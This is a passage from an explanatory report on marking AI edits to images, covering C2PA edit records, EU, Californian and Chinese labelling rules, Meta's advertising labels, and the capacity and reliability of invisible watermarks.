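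A laboratory with access to the same model might use the recipe to attempt a reconstruction, but a picture editor would learn more from the prompt. "Remove the police officer" shows the intention behind an edit, which a rectangle around the selected area can't. A mask can show that area more exactly than a rectangle. However, a prompt may contain private information, and C2PA tells signers to get the prompt writer's consent.

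Unsigned metadata can now hold similar details. IPTC (2025) added four fields to its photo standard that November, for the AI system, its version, the prompt and the name of the prompt's writer. It advises users not to treat the prompt's writer as the creator of the image. When IPTC added the same fields for video, it warned that entering the recorded prompt into an AI system would not necessarily produce the same video, because results differ for many reasons. A prompt is therefore better evidence of what someone asked for than of what the model produced.

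### One photograph with three edits

Suppose a newspaper's picture desk receives the flood photograph described earlier, crops it, lightens the shadows and uses a generative tool to remove a tree near the right-hand edge. The manifest below is invented, but its layout and field names follow C2PA's *Content Credentials JSON (crJSON) File Format Specification*, which defines a readable view of the binary record. The example leaves out hashes and shortens references and source types to their last words.

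```json
{
  "manifests": [
    {
      "label": "flood-edited",
      "claim.v2": {
        "claim_generator_info": { "name": "Example Editor", "version": "4.1" }
      },
      "assertions": {
        "c2pa.actions.v2": {
          "allActionsIncluded": true,
          "actions": [
            {
              "action": "c2pa.opened",
              "when": "2026-12-01T15:02:00Z",
              "parameters": { "ingredients": ["c2pa.ingredient.v3"] }
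            },
            {
              "action": "c2pa.cropped",
              "when": "2026-12-01T15:03:10Z",
              "digitalSourceType": "humanEdits"
            },
            {
              "action": "c2pa.adjustedColor",
              "when": "2026-12-01T15:04:25Z",
              "description": "Lightened shadows",
              "digitalSourceType": "humanEdits"
            },
            {
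              "action": "c2pa.edited",
              "when": "2026-12-01T15:07:40Z",
              "digitalSourceType": "compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia",
              "changes": [{
                "description": "Removed tree near right edge",
                "region": [{
                  "type": "spatial",
                  "shape": {
                    "type": "rectangle", "unit": "percent",
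                    "origin": { "x": 88, "y": 20 },
                    "width": 9, "height": 31
                  }
                }]
              }],
              "parameters": { "relatedAssertions": ["c2pa.ai-disclosure"] }
            }
          ]
        },
        "c2pa.ai-disclosure": {
          "modelType": "diffusion",
          "modelName": "Example Fill 2",
          "contentProfile": { "humanOversightLevel": "prompt_guided" }
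        },
        "c2pa.ingredient.v3": {
          "relationship": "parentOf",
          "activeManifest": "flood-original",
          "validationResults": { "activeManifest": { "failure": [] } }
        },
        "c2pa.hash.data": { "alg": "sha256", "hash": "..." }
      },
      "signature": {
        "certificateInfo": { "subject": { "O": "Example Software" } }
      },
      "validationResults": { "failure": [] }
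    },
    {
      "label": "flood-original",
      "assertions": {
        "c2pa.actions.v2": {
          "actions": [{
            "action": "c2pa.created",
            "when": "2026-12-01T09:41:00Z",
            "digitalSourceType": "digitalCapture"
          }]
        },
        "c2pa.thumbnail.claim": {},
        "c2pa.hash.data": { "alg": "sha256", "hash": "..." }
      },
      "signature": {
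        "certificateInfo": { "subject": { "O": "Example Cameras" } }
      },
      "validationResults": { "failure": [] }
    }
  ]
}
```

The newest manifest comes first, and its signature is a good place to start. Example Software signed the list of edits, and Example Cameras signed the record of the capture. Neither signature identifies the reporter or the newspaper. The empty "failure" lists mean that a validator found no problems. But anyone can type such a list, and C2PA notes that this readable view can't be verified independently, so a person who receives only the printed text needs the picture file to check it.

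The "opened" entry and its ingredient lead to the second manifest, where "created" and digitalCapture identify the starting point as a camera capture. The camera's thumbnail shows the whole frame, including the tree. The editing program's check of the camera's manifest found no failures. The desk's program set allActionsIncluded to "true", so Example Software is also stating that the list of changes is complete.

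The crop entry has a time and a source type but doesn't record which part of the frame was removed. The program could have marked the part it kept as a region of the ingredient. Because it didn't, the reader has to compare the pictures. The tone entry records that a person lightened the shadows, but not by how much. If the desk had used an automatic correction, algorithmicallyEnhanced would have been the better source type.

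An AI flag would have reduced the last action to "yes". The entry records that a generative model changed something inside a rectangle that covers 2.8% of the picture (9% of the width times 31% of the height). If that is true, the model did not alter the flood water outside the rectangle. Some of the pixels inside it may also be original, because the rectangle is only an outer limit. The linked disclosure names the model and the type of human involvement. A picture editor whose newspaper forbids removing objects could reject the photograph based on this entry alone.

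Software would have more trouble applying that rule. The word "tree" appears only in a free-text description, and nothing in the standard vocabulary distinguishes removing a tree from removing a police officer. The "removed" action means that a program took out an ingredient that someone had placed there earlier. For removing an object from the original scene, the white paper uses "edited", which could also mean that someone added the object. Software could therefore flag the file for review, but a person would still have to read the description or look at the thumbnail.

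### What a signer must include

Most of the detail in the flood photograph's record is voluntary:

| Field | Status | Effect if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Hard binding | Required, exactly one | Nothing ties the manifest to the file's exact bytes |
| "Created" or "opened" at the top of the list | Required | A validator rejects the claim |
| Parent ingredient for "opened" | Required | A validator rejects the claim |
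| Source type for "created" | Required | The reader doesn't learn how the file began |
| Source type for later actions | Optional in version 2.2; the white paper asks for at least one after a generative edit | A generative edit may look like any other |
| Time and software for each action | Optional in version 2.2; the white paper asks for both when a model is involved | The reader can't place the step in a sequence or see which tool performed it |
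| Region of interest | Recommended if the tool can record it | The extent of the change is undefined |
| allActionsIncluded | Optional | There may be other changes |
| AI disclosure | Optional, but must include a model type if present | The model may remain unknown |
| Prompts, seeds and settings | Optional | The reader can't see what the user asked for |

C2PA's rule on source types for new files is weaker than it looks. Version 2.2 of the specification requires the field, but its own example of a poster-making app omits it. In version 2.3, the checks for edit lists cover the position of the first entry and its links to ingredients, but include no test for a source type.

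If the picture desk followed the white paper but skipped everything optional, the record would still link to the camera original and include the composite source type, a time and the program's name. It would have no rectangle, description or model name. Apart from the link to the original, the reader would learn about as much as from the "modified" category in Adobe's automatic label. How useful a record is therefore depends largely on what toolmakers choose to write, and an honest signer can write very little. Signers can also remove private entries later, and dishonest signers can omit or invent entries.

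### Two examples that do not agree

The white paper calls the source type the main machine-readable signal for AI content, so many programs are likely to read only that field. But its examples use the field inconsistently, most clearly in two cases where a program opens an existing file and changes it with generative AI.

In one of the white paper's examples, a program called Fabrikam AI applies an "enhanced" action, and the source type is trainedAlgorithmicMedia, the code for fully generated material. In the other, a program removes a tree from a picture, and the source type is compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia. Under the white paper's definitions, the composite code fits both cases better. They limit the fully generated code to files that a model made without using existing media as a primary input, and describe the composite code in terms of "augmentation, correction or enhancement".

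The following table shows what a program would conclude if it looked only at the source type in the newest manifest.

| Example in the white paper | Actions | Source type | Conclusion from that field alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model makes a new picture | created | trainedAlgorithmicMedia | Fully generated, which is correct |
| A model enhances an existing file | opened, enhanced | trainedAlgorithmicMedia | Fully generated, which is wrong if the original was a photograph |
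| Someone places a generated picture in an existing file | opened, placed | trainedAlgorithmicMedia | Fully generated, though only one element may be |
| A model removes a tree | opened, edited | compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia | Partly generated, which is correct |
| A person edits a generated picture | opened, edited | humanEdits | No generative AI, although a model made the original |

A platform that relied on this field could give the more prominent label to the photograph with the less significant change. Under Meta's policy, a news photograph with some AI noise reduction would get the visible label for wholly generated pictures, while one with a tree or a police officer edited out would get the label in the menu. Meta's wording was at fault in 2024, but this error would come from the metadata.

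One possible defence is that an action's source type describes what the action contributed, not the whole file. That explains the codes for a generated picture placed in a photograph and for human edits to a generated picture. It also explains the code for the enhanced photograph if the model redraws every pixel. But the model also generates the background that replaces the tree, so that edit should have the fully generated code too. If the source type describes the whole file after the change, the tree example has the right code, but the enhanced photograph, the photograph with a generated insert and the retouched synthetic picture all have the wrong one.

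The most natural reading is that the code describes the kind of operation, as IPTC's name "Edited using Generative AI" suggests. If the code on a "placed" action describes the inserted item, only the enhancement example conflicts with this reading. C2PA could fix that example by changing one value. Until then, careful developers who copy different examples could label similar edits differently.

*Assertions and actions*, older guidance from the Content Authenticity Initiative, advises developers to use a "created" action with the composite code for a file that contains generated elements. Under the white paper's approach, the record would begin with "opened" if those elements were added to an existing photograph. A program that followed the older advice in that case could present an edited photograph as a new file, with no parent for the reader to consult.

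Programs that read manifests can avoid most of these errors by never relying on the source type alone. They should report a file as fully generated only if its own record begins with "created" and has the fully generated code. If the record begins with "opened", they should check each action and trace the parent back to its origin. A picture that a model generated and a person later edited then still counts as generated. If the parent has no manifest and no source type of its own, they should report the origin as unknown.

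### What today's tools write

No one appears to have published a count of how often real files contain these fields, so the evidence comes mainly from software documentation and the labels that people see. The evidence is strongest for the basic fields. The Content Authenticity Initiative's documentation for version 1 of the action format shows an entry from Adobe's Firefly with "created", a source type and the name of the software. The Initiative's newer *Writing assertions and actions* uses the current format and requires the list of actions to start with "created" or "opened". Its example for a generated file has the same three elements.

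Adobe's automatic record for generative tools may also name the model, but Adobe's list of what the record contains does not include regions, prompts or seeds.

Programs that read these records also mainly classify content. Google Messages separates edits made with AI tools from other edits. Google Search reads the same IPTC vocabulary from ordinary photo metadata, without a signed manifest, and added the composite code in July 2024, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Extracts Composite Images With Trained Algorithmic Media Types* (2024). IPTC had created the code almost a year earlier. A toolmaker that adopts a new term early may find that few programs recognize it.

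Software support for more detailed fields exists, but that doesn't mean programs use them. The actions module of *c2pa 0.79.4*, a library for the Rust programming language with source code published on docs.rs, handles both source types and regions of interest. A company that builds on the library doesn't have to invent a format for the tree's rectangle, but its editing program still has to track the changed area and pass it to the library. According to the older documentation, the initiative's software can read all actions in the current format but write only "most" of them.

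The AI disclosure assertion and generation recipes have the least public evidence of routine use. IPTC's prompt fields serve a similar purpose, and ExifTool, a widely used free metadata editor, quickly added support for them in October 2025. But ExifTool lets people type in a prompt by hand, and the fields don't show whether that prompt produced the picture.

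## Where is the line between editing and generating drawn?

C2PA's vocabulary can describe any edit, however small, and toolmakers choose how much of it to use. Lawmakers only have to decide which edits a company must mark as the work of AI. The EU, California and China have drawn that line differently. Meta has its own rule for advertisements, and one researcher has proposed replacing the single line with several scales.

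Suppose a newspaper has a photograph of a mayor talking to residents on a flooded street. Someone on the picture desk could use an AI tool to reduce noise, remove a blemish such as a dust spot, remove a person standing behind the mayor, or replace the real background with a generated street.

### The wording of Article 50

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets separate duties for providers and deployers of AI systems that produce synthetic content. Providers are companies, such as Adobe, that develop AI systems and offer them under their own names. Deployers are people and organisations, such as a newspaper, that use those systems professionally.

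Under Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act, providers must ensure that the images, video, audio and text their systems produce are "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The duty does not apply to the extent that the systems "perform an assistive function for standard editing" or do not "substantially alter the input data provided by the deployer or the semantics thereof".

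Article 50(4) of the Act requires deployers to disclose that a deepfake "has been artificially generated or manipulated". The Act defines deepfakes as AI-generated or manipulated pictures, sound or video that resemble real people, objects, places or events and would "falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". A hidden mark does not satisfy this duty, because viewers must be able to notice the disclosure without special software. A less obtrusive notice is enough for evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works.

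Deployers must also disclose that text was generated or manipulated by AI if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody holds editorial responsibility. This exception does not cover deepfake pictures, so a newspaper may print an AI-written article without a label if an editor has checked it, but must still label a deepfake photograph beside it.

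All of these duties now apply. Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026, and the EU postponed only the marking duty, for systems that were on the market before that date. The postponement came in the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). Providers of those systems had until 2 December to comply (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026). Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) marked the end of that grace period. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Nobody has to mark pictures that AI produced before 2 August.

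### Which edits the European Commission exempts

The Act does not define "standard editing" or "substantially alter". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026) are the most detailed official interpretation, although they do not bind courts. The Commission describes standard editing as preparing existing content for publication without generating new content. An edit goes beyond this if it affects the content's "meaning, style or intent". Whether an alteration is substantial depends on the case and on the same three factors.

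The Commission's examples of edits exempt from marking include noise reduction, sharpening, small crops, modest colour corrections, removing dust spots and red-eye, blurring faces, and adding pixels to fit a picture to a new shape. Edits that need a mark include face replacement, realistic imitation of a particular person's voice, and changes to somebody's body shape or skin colour. Removing, replacing or inserting people or objects needs a mark if it changes the meaning and substance of the content.

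Some operations appear on both lists. Lightening a picture is normally exempt, but extreme lightening that changes the message needs a mark. The exemption depends on the individual edit, so a program that can generate whole scenes does not have to mark the removal of a dust spot. Adobe's automatic record covers more than the EU requires because any use of a qualifying generative tool triggers it.

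The European Commission moved the line considerably between its draft and final guidelines. Its *Draft of the guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* (2026), published on 8 May, treated translating text with AI, removing objects and colourising black-and-white pictures as substantive changes that needed marks, according to the law firm Covington. The final guidelines, published ten weeks later, exempted translation and colourising and required a mark for a removed object only if the removal changed the meaning.

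The translation exemption shows how far the Commission moved towards a test based on meaning. A model writes every word of a machine translation, but a good translation keeps the original meaning. The exemption for colourising is harder to defend this way, because a model that colours an old photograph has to guess the colour of a uniform or a flag, and a viewer may well take the guess as fact.

Two other exemptions fit poorly with the Commission's own definition, under which standard editing is not supposed to generate new content. Extending the edge of a picture and filling in pixels for a new aspect ratio can both add scenery that the camera never recorded. These edits would have to rely on the second exception, for changes that are not substantial. Extra sky would probably qualify, but extra flood water in the mayor's street might not.

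The Commission draws a second line for visible deepfake labels. It says that removing a passer-by from the background, or replacing the background of a product advertisement for clearly aesthetic reasons, may not change a picture enough to make it a deepfake. But it warns that substantial AI editing of background details in journalistic images, beyond normal editorial practice, may affect how authentic the picture seems, so removing the same passer-by could require a label in a newspaper but not in an advertisement.

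### What the Code of Practice asks providers to record

The guidelines cover which edits need a mark, and the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) covers what the mark should contain. Independent experts wrote the Code for the Commission, which published the final version on 10 June 2026. Signing is voluntary, and companies that sign can use the Code to demonstrate that they comply with Article 50.

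Signatories to the EU's AI transparency code commit to marking pictures, video and audio with both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. The metadata only has to record whether the content is AI-generated or manipulated, with a digital signature and, where the system has a clock, a time-stamp. The wording doesn't clearly require the record to distinguish generated content from manipulated content. IPTC's *EU AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) points out that C2PA is the only existing technology that fits the description, although the code does not name it.

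More detailed information is optional. The Code encourages signatories to add the name of the AI system, the company and the time, and they may add the model and its version. For manipulated content, it encourages them to record the type of operation and gives "object removal" as the example. It also recommends combining several operations in one marker to limit complexity. That marker could still list a noise reduction and an object removal separately, but it need not include a time and a place for each, whereas an edit list in a content credential can.

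Bontcheva and colleagues require a detection tool to report any additional information it finds in the metadata or watermark. The tool may also show what share of the content AI changed and where. The Code suggests presenting this detail in tiers so that the public doesn't have to interpret it all at once.

The first draft of the Code, from December 2025, proposed a common taxonomy that separated "fully AI-generated" from "AI-assisted" content. The final Code has no "AI-assisted" class, and the required metadata has no scale of AI involvement. The distinction between generated and modified content remains mainly in the icons that deployers can put on deepfakes and on AI-written text about public affairs.

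The EU offers three icons. One shows "AI" with the word "generated", another shows "AI" with the word "modified", and a basic one shows only "AI". Deployers may design their own label, provided that "AI" is its main element. The Code only encourages distinguishing generated from modified content and adding further details, such as that a face has been altered. The experts leave a common method for disclosing the type of AI involvement to a future task force.

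According to the law firm Philip Lee, the "fully generated" icon is for content with no human-created elements and no human control apart from prompting, while the "partially modified" icon is for human-made content that AI has changed, such as a photograph of an empty flat to which a model has added furniture. If a model generates a portrait and a retoucher then repaints the hands, neither icon fits well, because the result contains human work but did not start as a human-made picture. C2PA's record would handle this case better because it lists the generation and the retouching as separate steps.

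The icons also don't cover ordinary edits. A photograph with reduced noise is not a deepfake, so it doesn't need the "modified" icon. A viewer who sees no icon can't tell whether AI wasn't used or was used too little for the law to require disclosure.

### California and China start from the system

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, applies to companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users. A 2025 amendment moved its start from 1 January to 2 August 2026. These companies must put a hidden disclosure into the images, video and audio that their systems create. To the extent that it is feasible, the disclosure must convey four things, directly or through a link:

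- the name of the company
- the name and version of the AI system
- the time and date when the system created or altered the content
- a unique identifier

The companies must also offer users an optional visible label. Adobe's automatic record has nearly the same fields, which helps explain its design.

The Act has no counterpart to the EU's exception for standard editing. It covers what a generative system "creates", but its required fields also refer to content that the system altered. A cautious company would therefore mark even a small repair if a generative model made it. The degree of alteration matters only from January 2027, when large platforms must start telling users if provenance data reliably indicates that a generative system created or substantially altered a file. From 2028, makers of cameras and other recording devices must let users include the maker's name, the device and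 the time in new files. Together, the rules will cover how files are captured and generated, but little of the editing in between.

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since September 2025, require a hidden label in the file's metadata and, for many services, a visible one. The hidden label records that the content is synthetic and gives the service provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. The accompanying national standard has a field with three values, for content that is, may be or is suspected to be AI-generated. These values show how sure the labeller is that the content is AI-generated, not how much AI was involved.

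The Measures build on China's 2022 rules for "deep synthesis", which define the technology broadly enough to include enhancing and restoring images. The hidden label therefore appears to be required even for noise reduction. The visible label is required only for services that generate or significantly alter content, such as face replacement and voice imitation. A provider can supply a file without the visible label at a user's request if it makes the user's own labelling duties clear and keeps a log for at least six months.

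### Meta's exemption for minor changes in advertisements

Meta appears to use different labelling thresholds for advertisements made with its own generative features and those made with third-party AI tools. Advertisements made with its own features get the "AI info" label if AI created or "significantly edited" the image, while Meta's wording for third-party tools is "created or edited". Meta says some advertisements will not have the label, for example when the changes are minor, such as resizing or colour correction.

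Background generation is one of Meta's two examples of a significant edit, so an advertiser who puts a real car in front of a generated mountain should expect a label from Meta. The European Commission uses almost the same case, a real product in an AI-generated setting, as an example of something that is not a deepfake if it does not mislead people about the product. Meta's rule here depends on how much of the image AI supplied, not on whether the image misleads buyers.

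The label is easy to miss because it appears on a screen that users reach through the advertisement's menu, and only sometimes next to the word "Sponsored". A stricter rule requires advertisers to disclose AI use themselves in advertisements about elections, politics or social issues.

### Declaring AI's role in a text on several scales

All of these rules sort content using one or two dividing lines. In *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production*, Xexéo (2026) argues that no single scale can describe how AI contributed to a piece of writing. For example, an author may write a paragraph and have AI correct it, or have AI write it and then check every claim. Xexéo proposes declaring separate facets, each with numbered levels, for a whole document, a section or a paragraph.

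The core model has three facets. Form describes how AI or anyone else reworked an existing text, from F0 for no change, through spelling, grammar and local style, to F4 for restructuring the argument. Generation describes how the text was produced, from G0 for a wholly human text to G5 for a designed multi-step pipeline. Evaluation describes how the text was checked, from E0 for no checking to E4 for independent or multi-stage validation. An extended model adds Intent (why the author used AI), Control (who directed the work) and Traceability (whether anyone could reconstruct it).

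Xexéo applies the scheme to the article that proposes it and gets (F4, G4, E3, I4, C2, T2). These codes mean that the text was restructured globally, came out of a long conversation with a model, and had a full human review. The model contributed to the ideas with the author guiding it, and part of the conversation is preserved as a record.

This is far more informative than "AI was used", but it is demanding for authors. The core model allows 150 combinations (5 × 6 × 5), and the extended model allows 18,750. Xexéo acknowledges that the scheme could create false precision if authors can't reliably tell neighbouring levels apart. One article classified by its own author does not show that two people would give the same text the same code. The codes are also declarations, and even the highest level of Traceability helps only if someone checks the records.

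Xexéo's facets also don't record whether an edit changed the account of events, which matters for the comparison with pictures. Form measures how extensively the text was reworked. If a reporter asks a model to tidy a story and it deletes the only sentence that mentions a second witness, the change is too local to be the restructuring of F4, but it isn't a matter of style like F3 either. Under the EU guidelines, that deletion would probably count as substantial, while correcting the story's spelling would be exempt.

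| Edit to a text | Similar edit to a photograph | EU marking duty | Xexéo's core facets |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI corrects the spelling | Noise reduction | Exempt | F1, G0 |
| AI smooths an awkward phrase | Removal of a blemish | Exempt if the change is minor | F3, G0 |
| AI deletes a witness from the story | Removal of a person | Probably applies | No level fits |
| AI writes a paragraph of background | Generated background | Applies | G2 to G5, depending on the process |

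### The four edits under each rule

The next table returns to the photograph of the mayor. In each case, a generative tool made the change, and the toolmaker is large enough for California's law to apply. For Meta, the picture is also an advertisement, and the advertiser used Meta's own tools. "Probably" means that the rule's wording favors one answer but doesn't settle it.

| Edit | EU hidden mark | EU visible deepfake label | California hidden disclosure | China hidden label | Meta advertising label |
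|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise reduction | No | No | Unclear | Probably | Probably not |
| Removal of a dust spot | No | No | Probably | Probably | Probably not |
| Removal of a person | If it changes the meaning | If the result would mislead | Probably | Probably | Not specified |
| Generated background | Probably | If the result would mislead | Probably | Yes | Yes |

The rules agree most about the generated background and least about small repairs. Repairing the dust spot needs no mark in the EU, probably needs one in California and China, and probably goes unlabelled on Meta. A company that sells one program everywhere can simply mark every generative edit. This satisfies the strictest rule but recreates the crowded flag problem, in which harmless repairs and serious changes get the same mark.

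Removing a person from a picture is the edit that matters most to news readers, and how the rules treat it is the least certain. In the EU, the answer depends on the meaning of the particular picture. Meta's advertising page gives no guidance on it. California and China probably require a hidden mark, but the fields they require would not show that a person had been removed.

If the hidden person had been a criminal suspect rather than a stranger, the table would change only for the EU. If the picture desk had removed the person with a conventional cloning brush, both EU columns would read "no", since Article 50 covers only AI systems. An edit therefore crosses the EU's line only if someone used AI and the change matters.

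### Technique, area or claim

A line based on technique is the easiest to automate, because the editing program can write the mark when a function runs, without interpreting the picture. Technique also gives some information about risk, since a generative model can produce a legible number plate that was never there and a healing brush can't. But technique is a poor guide to the result, as in the earlier example, where two photographers made the same change with different tools. Noise reduction makes this problem worse, because a program may use a simple filter, a neural network trained only to clean up images, or a generative model that redraws the whole frame, and the three results could look identical.

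Area seems more objective, since software can count the changed pixels. The figures below are invented but realistic for a 4,000 by 3,000 pixel photograph. Brightness runs from 0 to 255, and the last column is the number of changed pixels multiplied by their average change in brightness.

| Edit | Pixels changed | Share of picture | Average change per pixel | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise reduction | 12,000,000 | 100% | 3 | 36 million |
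| Removal of a dust spot | 400 | 0.003% | 60 | 24,000 |
| Removal of a person | 210,000 | 1.75% | 60 | 12.6 million |
| Generated background | 7,800,000 | 65% | 60 | 468 million |

A threshold of 1% of the picture would catch the removal of the person, but it would also catch the noise reduction. Weighting each pixel by how much it changed does not help, because the total for noise reduction is still nearly three times as large. A program could exempt the noise reduction by ignoring very slight changes. But brightening a dark foreground might change 40% of the pixels by 25 levels each, for a total of 120 million, and it would count as a bigger edit than removing the person. Text has the same problem, since deleting the word "not" changes only three letters but reverses the meaning of a sentence.

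None of the rules compared here relies on area alone, and these figures suggest why. Area still helps someone already examining a picture by showing where to look.

A line based on the picture's claim depends on whether an edit would lead people to believe something different about what happened. This is close to the EU's test and to what viewers presumably care about. Under this approach, removing a dust spot is trivial and removing a police officer isn't, whatever tool is used. It also works better for new tools than a list of techniques does.

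The difficulty is that what a photograph tells readers depends partly on its caption. If the newspaper prints the photograph under the caption "High Street under water on Tuesday", removing a bystander probably changes nothing that the reader is told. The same edit would make the false caption "Mayor faces flood alone" look true. The picture desk may write the caption hours after the editing program has saved the file.

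Article 50 partly allows for this by dividing the work. The provider adds a hidden mark when the tool runs, and the deployer, who knows the caption and the audience, decides whether to add a visible label. But to apply the exceptions in Article 50(2), the provider still has to judge whether an edit changes meaning. Adobe, for example, has to decide whether removing a person changes the substance of a photograph without knowing what the photograph will illustrate. People may disagree even with full context, and a provider who guesses wrong risks a fine. Marking too much is safer for the company, but it gives viewers a weaker signal.

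If an editing program recorded the operation in every file, such as "dust removal" or "object removal", its provider would not have to decide which operations matter, and publishers could apply their own rules. The Code of Practice encourages this for manipulated content but does not require it. The label "object removal" would still not distinguish removing a drinks can from removing a police officer.

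## What can a watermark say about edits?

The invisible watermark that signatories of the EU's Code of Practice add alongside signed metadata can hold very little data. *What Breaks Local Watermarks?* (Yao, Poór and colleagues, 2026) compares five methods with payloads of 32 to 256 bits. The word "tree" in the flood photograph's edit list would take up 32 bits as plain text. A watermark can therefore show only which system produced a file, which record belongs to it, where someone has altered it, or whether it has changed at all.

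### How a program hides bits in a picture

Most current watermarking methods use two neural networks, an embedder that adds the signal and an extractor that reads it. Meta researchers have published several of these methods, including Video Seal, the Watermark Anything Model (WAM) and Pixel Seal. *Pixel Seal* (Souček, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) explains the process in detail.

The embedder receives a small copy of the picture, 256 pixels on each side, and a message of 256 bits. It returns a faint pattern, which the program enlarges and adds to the original:

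marked picture = x + α · w · JND(x)

Here x is the original, w is the pattern, and α sets the overall strength. JND(x), for "just noticeable difference", is a map with high values at edges, where people overlook small changes, and low values in smooth areas such as sky. To read the message, the program shrinks the picture again, uses the extractor to get a number between 0 and 1 for each bit, and rounds each number.

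The engineers train the embedder and the extractor together. In each round, the embedder marks a picture, software damages it at random by cropping, rotating, darkening or compressing it, and the extractor tries to read the bits. Every wrong bit counts against both networks. A third network tries to tell marked pictures from unmarked ones, and the embedder receives a penalty when it succeeds. The embedder can most easily avoid that penalty by adding no mark, so Souček and colleagues begin with highly visible marks and gradually reduce their strength, α, from 1.0 to 0.2. When they used the low strength from the start, the extractor got 50% of the bits right, no better than guessing.

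### Payload, visibility and robustness

Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, an account of Google's watermarking system, write the training problem as follows:

minimise the average of ℓ( g( τ( f(x, c) ) ), c ), subject to d( x, f(x, c) ) ≤ ε

The embedder f puts the payload c into the picture x, and the extractor g tries to recover c after a random change τ, such as a crop. The function ℓ penalises errors, and d, which must not exceed ε, measures how different the marked picture looks from the original. A longer payload, harsher changes or a smaller ε all make the problem harder, so improving one usually worsens another.

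Pixel Seal's tests show the trade-off between visibility and robustness. Souček and colleagues trained three versions that differ only in how strongly the software exaggerates the mark for the third network. They then cropped and compressed 100 marked photographs and changed their brightness. A visibility score of 1 means that 75% of people would notice a difference from the original.

| Exaggeration during training | Bits still correct | Visibility score |
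|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 96% | 0.56 |
| 1 | 94% | 0.44 |
| 2.5 | 86% | 0.30 |

A longer payload leaves fewer pixels to carry each bit, which is easiest to see in methods that lay the message out as a grid. In *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* (2026), a payload of 1,024 bits leaves each bit a block 8 pixels wide. With 64 bits, the blocks on the same picture could be 32 pixels wide. Blurring or compression can wipe out the smaller blocks more easily.

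Lengthening a watermark's message sometimes makes it only slightly less robust. *Attack-Resilient Multi-Bit Image Watermarking Framework via Latent Coordinate Sign Clamping* (2026) compares 32-bit and 128-bit messages on 500 pictures and reports nearly the same robustness for both. The longer message has room for a user's identifier, a time and some other metadata.

A watermark can also carry more than 256 bits. Petrov, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *We Can Hide More Bits*, calculate that pictures could in theory carry orders of magnitude more than the few hundred bits that robust methods achieve. To demonstrate this, they enlarged Video Seal into a model called Chunky Seal, which carries 1,024 bits without losing image quality or robustness. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *High-Capacity Robust Watermarking Technology for High-Resolution Images*, embed 32,768 bits, or 4 kilobytes,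 in a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, which is enough for a short edit list. But their method writes each block of the message into its own region of the picture, so a crop would presumably remove part of the message.

### Marks that identify the system

SynthID-Image is mainly meant to show that a picture came from Google's AI services. By October 2025, Google had used it to mark more than ten billion images and video frames. The extractor calculates a detection score separately from the payload, so a checker can tell whether the mark is present without decoding any bits.

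Gowal and colleagues tested a version for partner companies, which also carries 136 bits, on 10,000 photographs. They applied 30 kinds of everyday change, such as compression, rotation, colour filters and added text, and set the threshold so that 0.1% of unmarked pictures would trigger a false alarm. The detector found 99.98% of the marked pictures when the strength of each change was random, and 99.72% when every change was at its harshest. WAM, the next best method, found 90.62% and 83.37%.

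Even at this threshold, a platform that checked a million unmarked photographs would falsely flag about 1,000 of them. It could raise the threshold, but it would then miss more marked pictures.

A positive result shows that a picture passed through a particular system, but the detection score alone contains no information about what the system did.

### Marks that identify the file

Pixel Seal's 256 bits can hold a different identifier for each picture, which software can use to look up the picture's manifest. A company can instead put the same 256 bits in every picture and check how many of the bits match. Either way, the company needs to know how often an unmarked picture would match by accident.

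Suppose the checker accepts a picture if at least 75% of the bits match, which is 192 of 256. If each bit of an unmarked picture behaves like a fair coin flip, about 128 will match on average. A standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the share of matches among n coin flips exceeds one half by t or more:

P ≤ e^(−2nt²) = e^(−2 · 256 · 0.25²) = e^(−32) ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴

An accidental match therefore has a probability of at most 1.3 in 100 trillion. Adding up the exact probabilities of 192 to 256 matches with Souček and colleagues' formula gives a smaller figure, about 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁶.

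This is the chance of matching one particular identifier. If a company has issued 10 billion identifiers and checks an unmarked picture against all of them, the upper limit on the chance of a false match is 10 billion times higher, or about 1 in 8,000. The exact calculation gives about 1 in 400,000.

Souček and colleagues regard the formula as an advantage because it lets a company estimate the false-alarm rate without collecting unmarked pictures. Gowal and colleagues reject its assumption because the bits from real extractors usually don't behave like fair coins. If the bits always flipped together in groups of four, for example, there would be only 64 independent flips, and the limit would be far higher, at e^(−8), or about 1 in 3,000.

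Gowal and colleagues instead compare a picture's score with the scores of n pictures they know are unmarked. If k of these score at least as high, the estimated chance of a false alarm is (k + 1) / (n + 1). This method doesn't rely on coin flips, but 9,999 comparison pictures can't support a figure below 1 in 10,000. The 10⁻¹⁴ figure follows from an assumption about the extractor, and nobody could confirm it by testing pictures.

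The threshold also determines which marked files pass. Souček and colleagues cropped, compressed and changed the brightness of 1,000 pictures from Meta's image generator, and 91% of the bits were still correct, or about 233 of 256, well above the 192 needed. On clips from Meta's video generator, where they used video compression instead, the average was only 70%, or about 179 bits, so the average clip would fail.

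Passing the threshold is easier than reading an identifier exactly. On compressed photographs, Pixel Seal read 99% of the bits correctly. If errors were independent, it would read all 256 bits correctly only about 8% of the time. To handle errors, a company can search its list for the closest identifier or use some of the payload for error correction, which leaves less room for information.

### Marks that show where an edit happened

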